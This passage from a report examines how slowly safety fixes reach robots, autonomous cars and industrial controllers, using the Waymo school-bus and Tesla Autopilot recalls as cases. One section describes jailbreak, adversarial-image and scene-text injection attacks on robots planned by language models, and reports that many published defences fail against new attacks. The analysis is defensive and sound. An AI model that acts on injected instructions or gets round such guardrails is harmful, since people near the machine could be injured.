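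IEC treats patching as a business decision, which an owner may delay if the patch costs more than the risk it removes. This comparison is sound only if the owner includes the risk to everyone near the machine.

### Measured delays in industry

Researchers have measured patching mostly on industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps, production lines and some robots. Wang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems*, followed over 100,000 devices visible on the internet. Fewer than 30% moved to a patched version within 60 days of a flaw's disclosure.

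Industrial devices can remain vulnerable years after a flaw becomes public. Rodda and Mavroudis (2025), in *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, found 68,243 industrial devices through Shodan, a search engine for connected equipment. About 1,200 of them were Rockwell controllers with a flaw that had been public since January 2018 and could let a remote attacker run code on them. Nearly 200 were still open to another flaw, which Rockwell had patched in July 2021, though it still offered the vulnerable version for download. About half of the Siemens controllers were unpatched.

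The devices found by these internet scans are not a fair sample of industry. Careful owners don't leave controllers open to the internet, and air-gapped sites don't appear in such scans. Some of the devices were also probably decoys that researchers set up to study attackers.

Surveys do include those sites, but they depend on what managers choose to report. In a survey by the security company Kaspersky, 31.4% of industrial organisations said they patched monthly, 46.9% every few months and 12.4% once or twice a year. Two surveys by another vendor, TXOne Networks, seem to conflict. SecurityWeek's *Organizations Still Not Patching OT Due to Disruption Concerns* reports that TXOne's 2024 survey of 150 executives found that 85% of organisations didn't patch regularly. In the later survey, described in TXOne Networks' *From Visibility to Action*, 90% said they patched frequently or very frequently.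 Industry is unlikely to have changed that much so quickly, so the questions probably differed.

In the later survey, only 24% of respondents said that updates reached more than 90% of their equipment. This coverage figure is more useful than a figure for patching frequency, because a factory that patches its office-style computers every month but never its controllers can truthfully report frequent patching.

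### Whether the gap is worth the delay

Unauthorised access from outside accounted for half of the incidents in SANS's *2025 State of ICS/OT Security Survey*. A real air gap would prevent most of those, but it doesn't stop malware that arrives on a USB drive or a contractor's laptop. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, crossed an air gap, most likely on a USB drive.

In June 2026, the last of Waymo's cars received new software 13 days after the rollout began. If a connected robot waits that long for a fix and an air-gapped one waits 212 days, the flaw lasts about 16 times as long on the air-gapped robot. The air gap then reduces the total risk of attack only if it makes an attack on any given day less than about a sixteenth as likely. A well-maintained air gap probably does that against ordinary criminals, though perhaps not against a government that can recruit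 an employee.

For other flaws, an air gap delays the fix without reducing the danger. A robot arm that fails to recognise a kneeling worker is just as dangerous without an internet connection, and workers face that danger 16 times as long. Air-gapped sites therefore need a way to stop or restrict machines between maintenance windows when a flaw could injure someone, even if they let most security patches wait.

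Air gaps also tend to disappear. Rodda and Mavroudis cite a survey in which 54% of businesses had remote access to their industrial equipment in 2024, up from 40% in 2022. If a site has relied on its air gap instead of patching for ten years, connecting one machine to the internet may expose all the flaws left unpatched in that time.

Owners who can't patch often get little help with alternatives. In *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!*, Huff, Gandu and Novák (2025) reviewed nearly 1,400 flaws that the US government lists as exploited by attackers. Only about 13% came with specific advice on what to do instead of patching. The researchers worked out alternatives for 198 flaws, most often dividing the network so that an attacker can't reach the vulnerable machine. They rated many of these as highly effective, but based the ratings on their own judgement rather than on attacks on real equipment.

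### When the maker closes or changes hands

Embodied, which made a companion robot for children called Moxie, announced in December 2024 that it was closing. Moxie needed the company's servers to hold a conversation. According to a letter from Embodied's chief executive, quoted by OSnews, former employees built OpenMoxie, a program that lets a family run a replacement server on its own computer. Owners needed a final over-the-air update to use it, and Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* warned that the company's servers would close by 30 January 2025, so a Moxie that stayed switched off until February missed the update.

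OpenMoxie kept the robots working after Embodied closed, but it made their flaws harder to fix. While Embodied ran the servers, it could correct a harmful reply for every child at once. Now each family has its own copy of the server software, and someone in each home has to install the correction. AppleInsider argued that Moxie would have survived the closure much better if it had processed speech locally. That is true, but a robot that still works after its maker closes also still has its flaws.

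iRobot's bankruptcy turned out better. The maker of the Roomba vacuum filed for protection from its creditors on 14 December 2025, when it still had 42% of the US market, according to Fortune (2025). Even in the worst case, owners could expect their vacuums to work without the app. Picea, its main manufacturer and lender, took over the whole company on 23 January 2026. iRobot (2026) also set up a separate US subsidiary to protect customers' data. By July the company was launching five new Roombas in the United States, as reported by Davis (2026), in *iRobot Debuts Five Self-Emptying Roombas, Most Under $1,000*.

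Picea had good reason to keep the service running, because it wanted to go on selling the brand it had bought. But iRobot did not say in its January announcement how long older Roombas would get updates. Neato, another robot vacuum maker, closed in 2023, and its parent company, Vorwerk, kept Neato's servers running only until October 2025, according to AppleInsider.

A server-side fix can protect machines that never get an update, as DJI's repair did for its vacuums. In 2025, Makris and Finisterre found that a remote-access service on Unitree's older Go1 robot dog let anyone see where the robots were, watch through their cameras, and take full control of any robot whose owner hadn't changed the default password. Unitree said it had shut the service down completely, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*.

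A company that is closing should switch off its remote-access services before the staff who understand them leave. It also needs to keep control of its domain names. If they lapse, a stranger can register them, and robots that don't check signatures might accept updates from the new owner.

### Computers too old for the new model

Tesla began fitting its third-generation driving computer in 2019 and a more powerful successor in 2023. From late 2024, major releases of its driving software, starting with version 13, went to cars with the newer computer, while older cars stayed on version 12. In January 2025 Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, said Tesla would have to replace the older computer for customers who had bought Full Self-Driving. In October its chief financial officer said Tesla planned to release a lighter form of version 14 for those cars in 2026.

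The older cars can still receive over-the-air fixes, and being a version behind doesn't by itself make them unsafe. But if Tesla corrected a dangerous behaviour by training a larger model that didn't fit on the old computer, its engineers would have to train and test a smaller model separately, and that model might not learn the correction as well. Tesla could replace the computers instead, but this would require workshop repairs, which its seat-belt recall suggests would be far slower than an over-the-air update. If neither option worked, the company could switch off the function, which customers had paid for.

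Industrial owners have faced this problem for years. In 2014 Siemens introduced encryption and authentication for some of its controllers, but the older S7-300 couldn't take the update. The S7-300 was still one of the two most common Siemens controllers in Rodda and Mavroudis's scan. In TXOne Networks' survey, 51% of respondents said compatibility problems with such end-of-life systems were a barrier to patching.

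### Copies of a model that anyone can download

Some developers publish the weights of models that control robots. Researchers at Stanford and other institutions released OpenVLA in 2024, and the company Physical Intelligence released its π0 model in February 2025. Anyone can download such a model, train it further for a particular robot arm and run it without contacting the developer again.

If the developer later finds that the model sometimes moves an arm towards a person's face, it can publish corrected weights and a warning. But it can't send them to the robots, and it probably doesn't know who has those robots. A laboratory that has trained its own version would lose that training if it swapped in the new weights, so it has to repeat the training on the corrected model and test the arm again.

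No one appears to have measured how quickly robot owners replace a flawed open model. The closest evidence comes from Ollama, a program for running downloaded language models on one's own computer. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked Ollama servers visible on the internet and checked whether they ran versions released before the fixes for five known flaws. Depending on the flaw, between 0.43% and 2.90% of the outdated servers upgraded during the study, and another 30% to 65% disappeared from view. For each flaw, between 882 and 1,796 new servers appeared already running an outdated version.

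Some of the servers that disappeared may have upgraded behind a firewall or moved to a new address, so the true upgrade rate is probably higher. Ollama is also ordinary software, which is easier to replace than a model that someone has retrained. Still, a developer who publishes corrected weights should expect many people to keep using the old weights and some to start using the old weights after the warning.

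Open weights also have an advantage, because users can study and correct a flaw themselves even if the developer has shut down. This helps a robotics laboratory much more than a household, and it only helps users who know about the flaw.

### Stopping a machine that has not checked in

One proposed answer is time-limited operation. Each machine holds a signed permit that expires after, say, 90 days. It gets a new permit when it contacts the maker and has the latest safety fixes. If the permit runs out, the machine slows down or refuses to start new tasks.

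An operating permit that expires could greatly reduce exposure. Suppose 2% of a fleet of 10,000 robots never get a fix, and each of those 200 has five years of use left. They would add 1,000 robot-years of exposure without a limit, compared with about 49 under a 90-day limit. The permit has to depend on the software version, because otherwise a robot could check in every week and keep running without installing any updates.

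The main objection to time limits is that a machine out of contact with its maker may be safe, and its owner may badly need it. They also make every machine depend on the maker's servers. If those servers fail for longer than the permit lasts, or the maker goes bankrupt, the whole fleet stops. An unscrupulous maker could withhold permits to sell subscriptions. Time limits also do little against an attacker who already controls the robot, since the attacker can remove the check or set back the clock.

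A rescue robot might have spent eight months in a storeroom without a connection when an earthquake destroys the local mobile network. If its maker releases four safety fixes a year on average, at random times, the robot has a 93% chance of lacking at least one. A 90-day limit on time offline would prevent it from starting.

The rescuers should use the robot even though it is very probably out of date. Suppose the missing fixes make it injure someone once in 10,000 hours, and that for every 200 hours of searching it finds one survivor who would otherwise have died. Over a 72-hour search, it would be expected to cause 0.0072 injuries and save 0.36 lives. These figures are invented, but the flaw would have to be 50 times as dangerous for the expected injuries to equal the lives saved.

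The time limit can still help if it triggers earlier. The robot's charging dock could connect to the fire station's network and sound an alarm after a week without contact, while there is time to fix the problem. At the disaster site, the robot would display its software's age and move slowly near people unless a rescuer turned a physical key. The team could also bring a laptop with the latest signed software, as an engineer does at an air-gapped factory.

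A strict limit suits machines that people can easily do without for a few days, such as robot lawnmowers. For a robot that lifts patients, expiry should at most stop it from starting new lifts, and hospital staff need a way to override the block.

### Letting someone else make the repair

Escrow would deal more directly with a maker's bankruptcy. The maker deposits its source code, build tools and signing keys with an independent organisation, which releases them if the maker closes or ends support. Someone else can then write a fix that the machines will accept.

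The stored keys would be a valuable target for thieves. In a safer arrangement suggested by Uptane's design, the maker would use its root keys to approve a successor's new keys and never hand over its own. A successor may also need the training data to correct learned models. That data may include video from customers' homes, which the maker may have no right to pass on.

Escrow also doesn't fund the work. A maker could set aside money from each sale to pay for it. At $40 a robot, 50,000 sales would raise $2 million, enough to employ two engineers for five years at $200,000 a year each. The money would have to be held outside the company, or the company's creditors could claim it.

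Some laws now require a minimum support period, which tells buyers how long they can expect fixes. Without other safeguards, buyers still depend on the company to provide those fixes. The period may also end long before the machine wears out, since industrial systems typically stay in production for decades, according to IEC.

Owners could also have the right to repair their machines' software themselves. This would suit hospitals and factories with capable technicians, and it would remove one reason owners refuse updates, which may erase their own changes. *Empowering IoT Firmware Secure Update with Customization Rights* (2025) proposes dividing firmware into modules so that owners can customise their devices while the vendor keeps the software secure. On small test devices, security patches loaded faster with this design than with a common existing method, but loading time is a minor part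 of most patching delays.

A well-meant local change to the braking software could hurt someone, and the maker and the hospital would then dispute who was responsible. While the maker still supports the robot, it makes sense to let local staff disable functions and isolate the robot from the network, but not rewrite its safety software. After support ends, requiring the maker's approval protects nobody, so owners should have a way to install other software, perhaps by holding down a switch inside the casing, which a remote attacker could not do.

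### Limits that need no update

Some protection can be built into a machine's hardware, where a hijacker can't switch it off over a network as they can a Unitree G1's collision detection. A small enough motor can't break a bone, and a mechanical stop keeps an arm from swinging into a walkway. A switch that cuts power to the Bluetooth radio would have blocked the 2025 attack on Unitree's robots, whatever firmware they ran.

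Hardware limits are the only measure here that works for every case in the table above, including a downloaded model that its developer has lost track of. But they restrict the machine all the time, not just when it has a flaw. A robot that is too weak to hurt a patient can't lift one either, and a car that can't exceed 30 km/h is no use on a freeway. Hardware limits also do little to stop a machine from going to the wrong place. A slow delivery robot can still stop on a railway crossing, and if its maker has gone out of business, only its owner can keep it away from the tracks.

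## Repairing learned behaviour and checking that the repair works

An update can reach every machine in a fleet without fixing the dangerous behaviour. The risk is greatest with learned behaviour, because engineers often don't know exactly what caused it and so can't be sure they have removed the cause.

### Why there is no faulty line to correct

When a route planner's code treats feet as metres, an engineer can find the faulty line, correct it and predict what the program will then do. A learned model has no single line to correct, because training adjusts millions or billions of weights until the model's outputs are mostly right, and each weight affects many behaviours. If a hospital robot fails to detect someone kneeling on the floor, the fault is spread over weights that also help it recognise standing people, trolleys and open doors.

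Engineers can still learn something about the cause, such as that the training videos contained few kneeling people or that the robot fails only in dim corridors. But they then have to change the training and test the new model. It may detect kneeling people but also start braking for laundry bags.

A fault can also lie in how two parts of the software interact, as in Waymo's school-bus case, and tests of either part alone might miss it.

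### Four kinds of repair

The times in this table are rough estimates for a maker with its own engineers and test machines, and do not include delivery to the fleet.

| Repair | Time to prepare | What it covers | What it may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data and full retraining | Weeks to months | The new cases and often similar ones that nobody listed | Anything the model does |
| Fine-tuning | Days to weeks | Mostly cases close to the new examples | Skills that the new examples don't exercise |
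| Rule or filter around the model | Hours to days | Cases its author foresaw and the sensors can detect | Normal work, through needless stops |
| Changed map or operating limit | Minutes to hours | Known places, times or conditions | Service there, but not the model |

Fine-tuning means training the existing model a little further on a small set of new examples. It takes much less computation than training a new model, but a model fine-tuned only on examples of kneeling people may get worse at something else, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old examples with the new ones reduces the problem. Engineers still have to rerun all the old tests because they can't predict which skill will get worse.

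A rule leaves the model unchanged and overrides it in certain cases. For example, the hospital robot could stop whenever a heat sensor detects something warm near the floor. That would protect people the model has never learned to recognise, but the robot would also stop for radiators. A rule also depends on the information it receives. A rule against moving while a school bus has its stop arm out does nothing if the car hasn't detected the arm.

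Waymo's repair to how its cars behave around school buses seems closer to a rule change than to retraining, although the company did not describe it in detail. According to NHTSA's copy of the recall report, the new software no longer prioritises getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for the bus. That may be why the first cars received the update six days after Waymo decided on an urgent fix.

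Makers can use these repairs in turn, with an operating limit on the first day, a rule within the week and a retrained model months later. If they stop at the rule whenever incidents cease, rules accumulate, and a later change to the model can disrupt any of them. A maker that does retrain should test the new model with the rule switched off, because otherwise it can't tell whether the model has improved or the rule is still catching its mistakes.

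### Attacks through words and pictures

Some robots use a language model to turn a request into a plan. Others use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. An attacker may be able to use prompts to bypass such a robot's safety training (a jailbreak), or show it an adversarial image, one designed to make the model misinterpret the scene. These are also flaws in learned behaviour, and the maker has the same four kinds of repair available.

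In *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026) traced how attacks could pass through a wheeled robot that gets its plans from a language model in the cloud. They identified six points where untrusted information enters the system or commands leave it, and followed three routes from an outsider to an unsafe movement. On one route, nothing between the user's words and the motors independently checked whether the command made sense. On another, the robot's vision system turned something in the scene into text that the language model treated as an instruction. They analysed a design, so they didn't measure how often such attacks work.

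In that design, another company runs the language model, and the robot's maker can't retrain it. If someone finds a jailbreak, the maker can add a filter or restrict the robot, but must wait for the supplier to fix the model itself. The supplier may also change the model for its own reasons, which could alter the behaviour of every robot that uses it without any update to the robots. Nagaraja and colleagues therefore treat the model as an untrusted adviser whose plans always need checking.

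*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) tested RoboGuard, a separate program that checks a robot's plan against safety rules adapted to its surroundings. Under jailbreak attacks, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92% to below 2.5%.

Defences that try to recognise hostile wording have done much worse against new attacks than in their original tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues designed attacks against 12 published defences for language models. Most of these defences had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The study did not test robots, but robots use the same kinds of language model.

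The difference is plausible because an attacker has many more ways to reword a request than a robot has to hit someone. RoboGuard still depends on accurate information about the room, so a misleading image might let an unsafe plan through. It also needs a readable plan, and a vision-language-action model may produce only motor commands. In that case, a filter has to work on speed, force and position.

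Even a small failure rate matters when attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 2.5% chance of success, 50 attempts would give a 72% chance of at least one unsafe action. A maker should limit repeated attempts and expect to test its defences against new attacks next year, even if they passed this year's tests.

### Waymo's school-bus repair

Waymo's recall 25E084 covered 3,067 vehicles, all capable of driving without a person on board. The faulty software reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025. Waymo linked 12 citations and no collisions to the flaw, with the first citation on 25 September and the last on 14 November.

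Austin's school district counted more violations by Waymo cars, 19 between the start of the school year and 20 November 2025. It had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to the company, objects that five of the violations came after Waymo had assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. In one of the five, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating its cars from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m.

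Those five violations don't show that the new software failed, because some or all of the five cars may still have had the old version. Waymo didn't finish installing the new one until 17 November, and the district's 19 videos end on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Waymo's assurance was still premature, and the district had no way of knowing which cars had the fix.

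The violation of 1 December is harder to explain, because every affected car had the update by then. One still passed a bus that had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute while students boarded, according to the district's account in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. Waymo decided on the recall the next day. In its report of 10 December, the company dated the last related citation to 14 November, so it had either attributed the December violation to something else or not received a citation for it.

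Waymo refused to suspend service around schools. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported that the company believed its updated cars did better than human drivers in these situations. Waymo may be right, but a fair comparison needs the number of stopped buses that its cars and human drivers each met, which neither side has published. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* puts illegal passes by all drivers in Austin at a little over 7,000 a year, and Waymo's cars had made 24 by mid-January.

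Austin's figures suggest some improvement. The district counted about 1.5 violations a week up to 14 November and five more in the next two months, or roughly 0.6 a week. Leaving out about three weeks of school holidays raises the later rate to 0.9. If the old rate had continued through the remaining school weeks, there would have been about a 14% chance of five violations or fewer, so the drop could be luck.

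### Which failures were the software's

The later violations probably had several causes, and the recall remedy addressed only one.

| Date | Violation | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 citations that Waymo linked to the recall | Software, according to Waymo |
| 1 December 2025 | Car passes a bus in Austin while students board | Not public |
| 12 January 2026 | Car stops, asks for help and then passes the bus | Wrong answer from a remote assistant |
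| 14 January 2026 | Car passes a bus on a special-needs route | Not public |
| 25 March 2026 | Car passes a bus while children board | Not public |

On 12 January the car was the first oncoming vehicle to stop for the bus, but the assistant's mistake then caused it to drive on. Six vehicles, including the car, passed the bus, according to the NTSB, and people were driving the other five.

New driving software can't stop an assistant from giving a wrong answer, but Waymo could make such a mistake less dangerous. It could train its staff better, show them clearer video, or require a second person to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. It could also have the car stay stopped whenever its own sensors detect a stop arm, whatever the assistant answers. However, a car that mistook a road sign for a stop arm might then stand in traffic for a long time.

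Some incidents may have had a cause other than the August software. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. Any that came before August can't have resulted from that software. Waymo also worked with the Austin district to collect data on different patterns of bus lights, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. That suggests its cars sometimes had trouble recognising the signals, rather than recognising them and then deciding to move.

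Riggs, a researcher who looked into the Austin cases, told KQED that they were "not precisely the same" and that Waymo's cars were not entirely at fault in all of them. Riggs also argued, in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, that a fleet that receives patches shouldn't make the same error twice. Both points can be right, but a new error with the same result is just as dangerous to children getting off a bus.

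NHTSA seems to have recognised early that the system extends beyond the car. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo on 3 December, defined the system under investigation to include equipment and software outside the car. It asked what remote assistants do when a car meets a school bus, how many stopped buses each car had met, and what relevant changes Waymo had made since March 2020.

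### What the investigations have found

NHTSA closed that first investigation in November 2026 and opened a recall query, its procedure for checking whether a remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA will also use it to look for the causes of the later incidents. The query could lead to a new or wider recall, but NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed.

Most of the known incidents came after the update, but the update may still have reduced how often they happened. The faulty software was widespread for only about two months before Waymo finished the update, whereas about nine months of school followed. Even if the update had cut the weekly rate by three-quarters, slightly more incidents would have happened after it than before. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the numbers needed to settle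 the question are confidential.

Waymo answered that it had received no citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). If so, the cars have probably improved, although schools were closed for part of that time and a citation usually requires a camera or a police officer. Waymo's own recordings would be better evidence, since its monitoring detected the first known event without a citation.

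The NTSB has added the March violation to its own separate investigation, as reported in Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear until early 2028.

### Tesla's Autopilot remedy

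When Tesla recalled about two million cars over Autopilot, the remedy had to change how drivers behaved. Drivers were relying on Autopilot too much or using it on unsuitable roads, and NHTSA had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. The December 2023 update made warnings larger, checked drivers more strictly when they used Autopilot off highways, and suspended Autopilot for a week if a driver repeatedly failed to pay attention.

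On 25 April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry, RQ24009, into whether Tesla's Autopilot recall update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. In nine of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. In another five, the driver overrode the system by accident, and six happened on slippery roads, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults*.

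Some drivers would crash even with good safeguards, so twenty crashes among two million cars don't prove that the update was useless. A proper test would compare crashes per mile on Autopilot before and after the update. NHTSA's own trials are better evidence than the crash count, because when the camera that watches the driver was covered, the agency found no difference in when the warnings began in updated and older cars.

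Part of the remedy also took effect only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily switch it off. A car could therefore count as repaired without having one of the safeguards active. Tesla had sent out other updates that seemed to address the same concerns but were not part of the recall, and NHTSA wanted to know why. Those updates make the remedy harder to judge, since they might account for any fall in crashes.

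More than two and a half years later, nearly 99% of the cars have the update, but NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion on whether the update made drivers safer.

### The rule of three

Suppose a repaired car has met n stopped school buses and behaved correctly every time. If its true failure rate is p, and the encounters are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

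(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is p ≈ 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, a car needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure.

A single failure makes the task longer, but it doesn't mean starting again:

| Failures seen | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
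|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,800 |

A large fleet can collect 3,000 encounters quickly, but that may be too few to show that a repair worked if the fault was rare to begin with. Suppose, for illustration, that Waymo's fleet meets 3,000 stopped school buses a week and, before the repair, passed two of them illegally. The old failure rate was then 1 in 1,500. A week with no illegal passes after the update would show only that the new rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, which was also true of the faulty software. To show a tenfold improvement, to less than 1 in 15,000, Waymo would need 45,000 clean encounters, or 15 weeks of school. When Waymo decided on the recall on 2 December, the whole fleet had been running the update for 15 days.

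A staged test can't replace this. In early December, the Austin district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours. School Transportation News reports that Waymo's cars committed two or three more violations afterwards. Even if the two Waymo cars in the test had each passed a bus 60 times without a mistake, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been 2.5%, far above the 1 in 1,500 in the example. Such a session can help engineers collect data or reproduce a known fault, but it can't show that a rare fault is gone.

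The rule also assumes that the trials resemble the situations the machine will meet later. Trials of three thousand buses on sunny afternoons are weak evidence of how the buses will behave on a dark, rainy morning. The rule doesn't help against attackers either, because they look for the one input that fails. A million ordinary requests without a failure give no upper bound on how often a new jailbreak will work. Strictly speaking, the count also restarts whenever the maker changes the relevant software, so a company that updates its cars every few weeks may never collect 15 weeks of evidence on one version. It can reasonably carry over some evidence if the change was small.

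### When to stop the clock

Patch latency should be measured to the date a machine has a fix that works, which may be later than the date an update is installed. Waymo's update reached its last car 56 days after the first known event. If the violation of 25 March 2026 came from the same flaw, the latency was at least 184 days. If it had another cause, 56 days may be right for the original flaw, but the danger to children at bus stops still lasted at least 184 days. Makers could usefully report both how long each flaw lasted, which engineers need to know, and how long the danger lasted, which matters to parents.

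Nobody can ever be certain that a learned behaviour has gone, so the time to repair it can't be measured up to the point of certainty. Using the rule of three, a maker can instead choose the required bound on the failure rate before releasing the update. It might promise to call the repair effective once the evidence shows a failure rate below 1 in 15,000. This gives the repair a definite completion date, and until then it is installed but unconfirmed. If the same failure returns later, the maker reopens the case and counts the time from the original date.

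Engineers can also test a repair by replaying recorded failures. If the old software fails in all 25 replays and the new software passes them all, they have good reason to think they found the cause. The rule of three only puts an upper bound of 12% on the new software's failure rate in similar cases, but that is far below the old software's 100%. Replay can't detect new faults in other situations, so it works best alongside monitoring on the road.

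A small fleet, or one facing a very rare danger, may not have enough encounters to establish the bound. A hospital with ten robots that each meet one kneeling person a day would need 300 days to collect 3,000 encounters without a failure. It could pool its results with other hospitals that use the same software, or keep the robots slow near people in the meantime. Pooling requires the maker to publish the number of encounters as well as the number of failures, and in the school-bus case those totals remain confidential.

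## Recalls of vehicles, aircraft and medical devices

While those totals stay confidential, outsiders must rely largely on the maker's word that a repair is complete. US law reduces that reliance for road vehicles through recalls, in which the maker declares a safety defect, offers a free remedy and reports its progress for five years. Aviation and medicine have their own procedures, which differ in who can stop a machine and how the fix reaches it.

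### How a US vehicle recall works

A recall begins when the maker or NHTSA decides that a vehicle breaks a federal safety standard or has a safety defect. A defect qualifies if it creates an unreasonable safety risk, as GAO describes the test, even if it hasn't hurt anyone. The maker then has to meet a series of deadlines:

1. Within five working days, it files a report with NHTSA that identifies the vehicles, describes the problem and sets out its plan for a free remedy.
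2. Once it has notified NHTSA, it may not sell new vehicles with the defect until they have the remedy.
3. At least five days before writing to owners, it sends NHTSA a draft of the letter.
4. Within 60 days of filing, it notifies owners by first-class mail. If the remedy isn't ready, it sends an interim letter and a second one later.
5. Within 30 days of the end of the quarter in which it notifies owners, it files its first progress report.

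The maker must also keep lists of owners and dealers. Under NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), larger makers must update each recalled vehicle's repair status online at least once a week for 15 years.

The five-day filing deadline starts when the maker decides that it has a safety defect, so the investigation before that decision can take far longer than the filing. A maker that delays too long risks a fine. The 60-day deadline applies to the letter to owners, not the repair. From 2021 to 2025, makers had a final remedy within 60 days in 79% of vehicle recalls, but those recalls covered only 53% of the recalled vehicles, according to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026).

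Federal law doesn't require owners to have a recalled car repaired, although rental companies may not rent one out until it is fixed.

NHTSA can order a recall but rarely has to, because manufacturers usually file one themselves. The agency's annual report separately counts "influenced" recalls, broadly those that its own inquiries helped bring about. In 2025 these made up 102 of 891 vehicle recalls but covered 14.8 million of the 29.3 million vehicles recalled.

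### Why an installed update still needs a recall

In late September 2021, Tesla updated Autopilot to recognise parked emergency vehicles better. NHTSA, which was already investigating a series of crashes into such vehicles, told Tesla that a manufacturer must file a recall notice for any over-the-air update that mitigates a safety defect (Fortune, 2021). The requirement applies even if the update is already on every car, as it was when Waymo decided on its school-bus recall.

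The argument over the word "recall" intensified in February 2023, when Tesla recalled 362,758 cars that had its Full Self-Driving Beta software or were about to get it. According to NHTSA's *Full Self-Driving Software May Cause Crash* (2023), a car might drive straight from a turn-only lane, pass a stop sign without fully stopping, enter a junction on a yellow light without due caution, or respond too little to a change in the speed limit.

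NHTSA had found the problems in its own tests, according to PBS, and Tesla knew of no deaths or injuries. The company disputed the findings but agreed to a voluntary recall "out of an abundance of caution" (Fortune, 2023). The remedy was a free over-the-air update, and Tesla expected to send letters to owners by 15 April, two months after filing.

Elon Musk objected that calling a software update a recall was "anachronistic and just flat wrong", in a post quoted in WardsAuto's *Feds Order Recall of All Autopilot-Equipped Teslas*. A petition to change the term gathered 1,483 signatures in just over an hour. NHTSA replied that the law requires a recall for any repair that remedies an unreasonable safety risk, including a software update. It also told Teslarati that owners need to know about the defect in case the download fails or the remedy proves inadequate.

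Musk has a point about the word "recall", because to most drivers it means a trip to a dealer. About four in ten owners give inconvenience as a main reason for leaving a recall repair undone, according to 网通社 (2026), a Chinese motoring news service. Some of them may assume that a software recall also requires a visit, and put off an update that needs only a tap on a screen.

That argument supports a different label, but the legal duties would be worth keeping under any name. Without a filing, the public would have no dated description of the defect and no count of repaired cars. NHTSA could report that 96.5% of the cars had the FSD Beta remedy after eight quarters only because Tesla had to keep counting. NHTSA's reason for notifying owners applies mainly to the remaining 3.5%. When it monitors recall progress, the agency also classes every recall with an over-the-air remedy as high-risk,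 along with those involving air bags or school buses.

The letter notifying owners is the easiest part of a recall to change. In 2024 Tesla began correcting a tyre-pressure warning fault in about 700,000 cars before the formal notices went out, so many owners presumably received a notice after their car had been fixed. NHTSA has proposed requiring electronic notice in addition to first-class mail, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. At a meeting in November 2026, the agency said it would keep regulating over-the-air recalls like other recalls but was looking at more flexible ways to notify owners. It invited public comments until 5 December.

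### The Jeep hack of 2015

In July 2015 two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, showed that they could take over a Jeep Cherokee remotely. They changed the car's speed and controlled its brakes and transmission through its infotainment system (Claims Journal, 2016). NHTSA received their report on 20 July, and three days later Fiat Chrysler's US company, FCA US, filed a recall of about 1.4 million vehicles.

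Those three days are a small part of the patch latency. In a chronology filed with the recall, FCA US (2015) stated that an outside security test had found the weakness in January 2014, 18 months earlier. The weakness was a communications port, left open by mistake, that accepted commands from unauthenticated sources. FCA US knew of no attacks outside research, so the delay may have done no harm, but the company could not have known that in advance.

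The first protection came on 23 July, when the company and its wireless provider, Sprint, blocked remote access to the port at the network level. FCA US's *Statement* (2015) notes that this required nothing from customers or dealers. Like a server-side fix, the block could therefore protect a car whose owner had never heard of the problem. It was an interim measure, and NHTSA's recall summary, reproduced in *Chrysler (fca Us, Llc)*, cautioned that it might not cover every vehicle and did not address other ways of getting in.

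The remedy itself had to go into each car's radio. Owners could install it from a USB stick that the company posted to them, download it themselves or visit a dealer. The counts in FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016) and FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) give these completion rates:

| Report | Vehicles remedied | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (third quarter of 2015) | 537,305 | 38.1% |
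| 2 | 967,732 | 68.6% |
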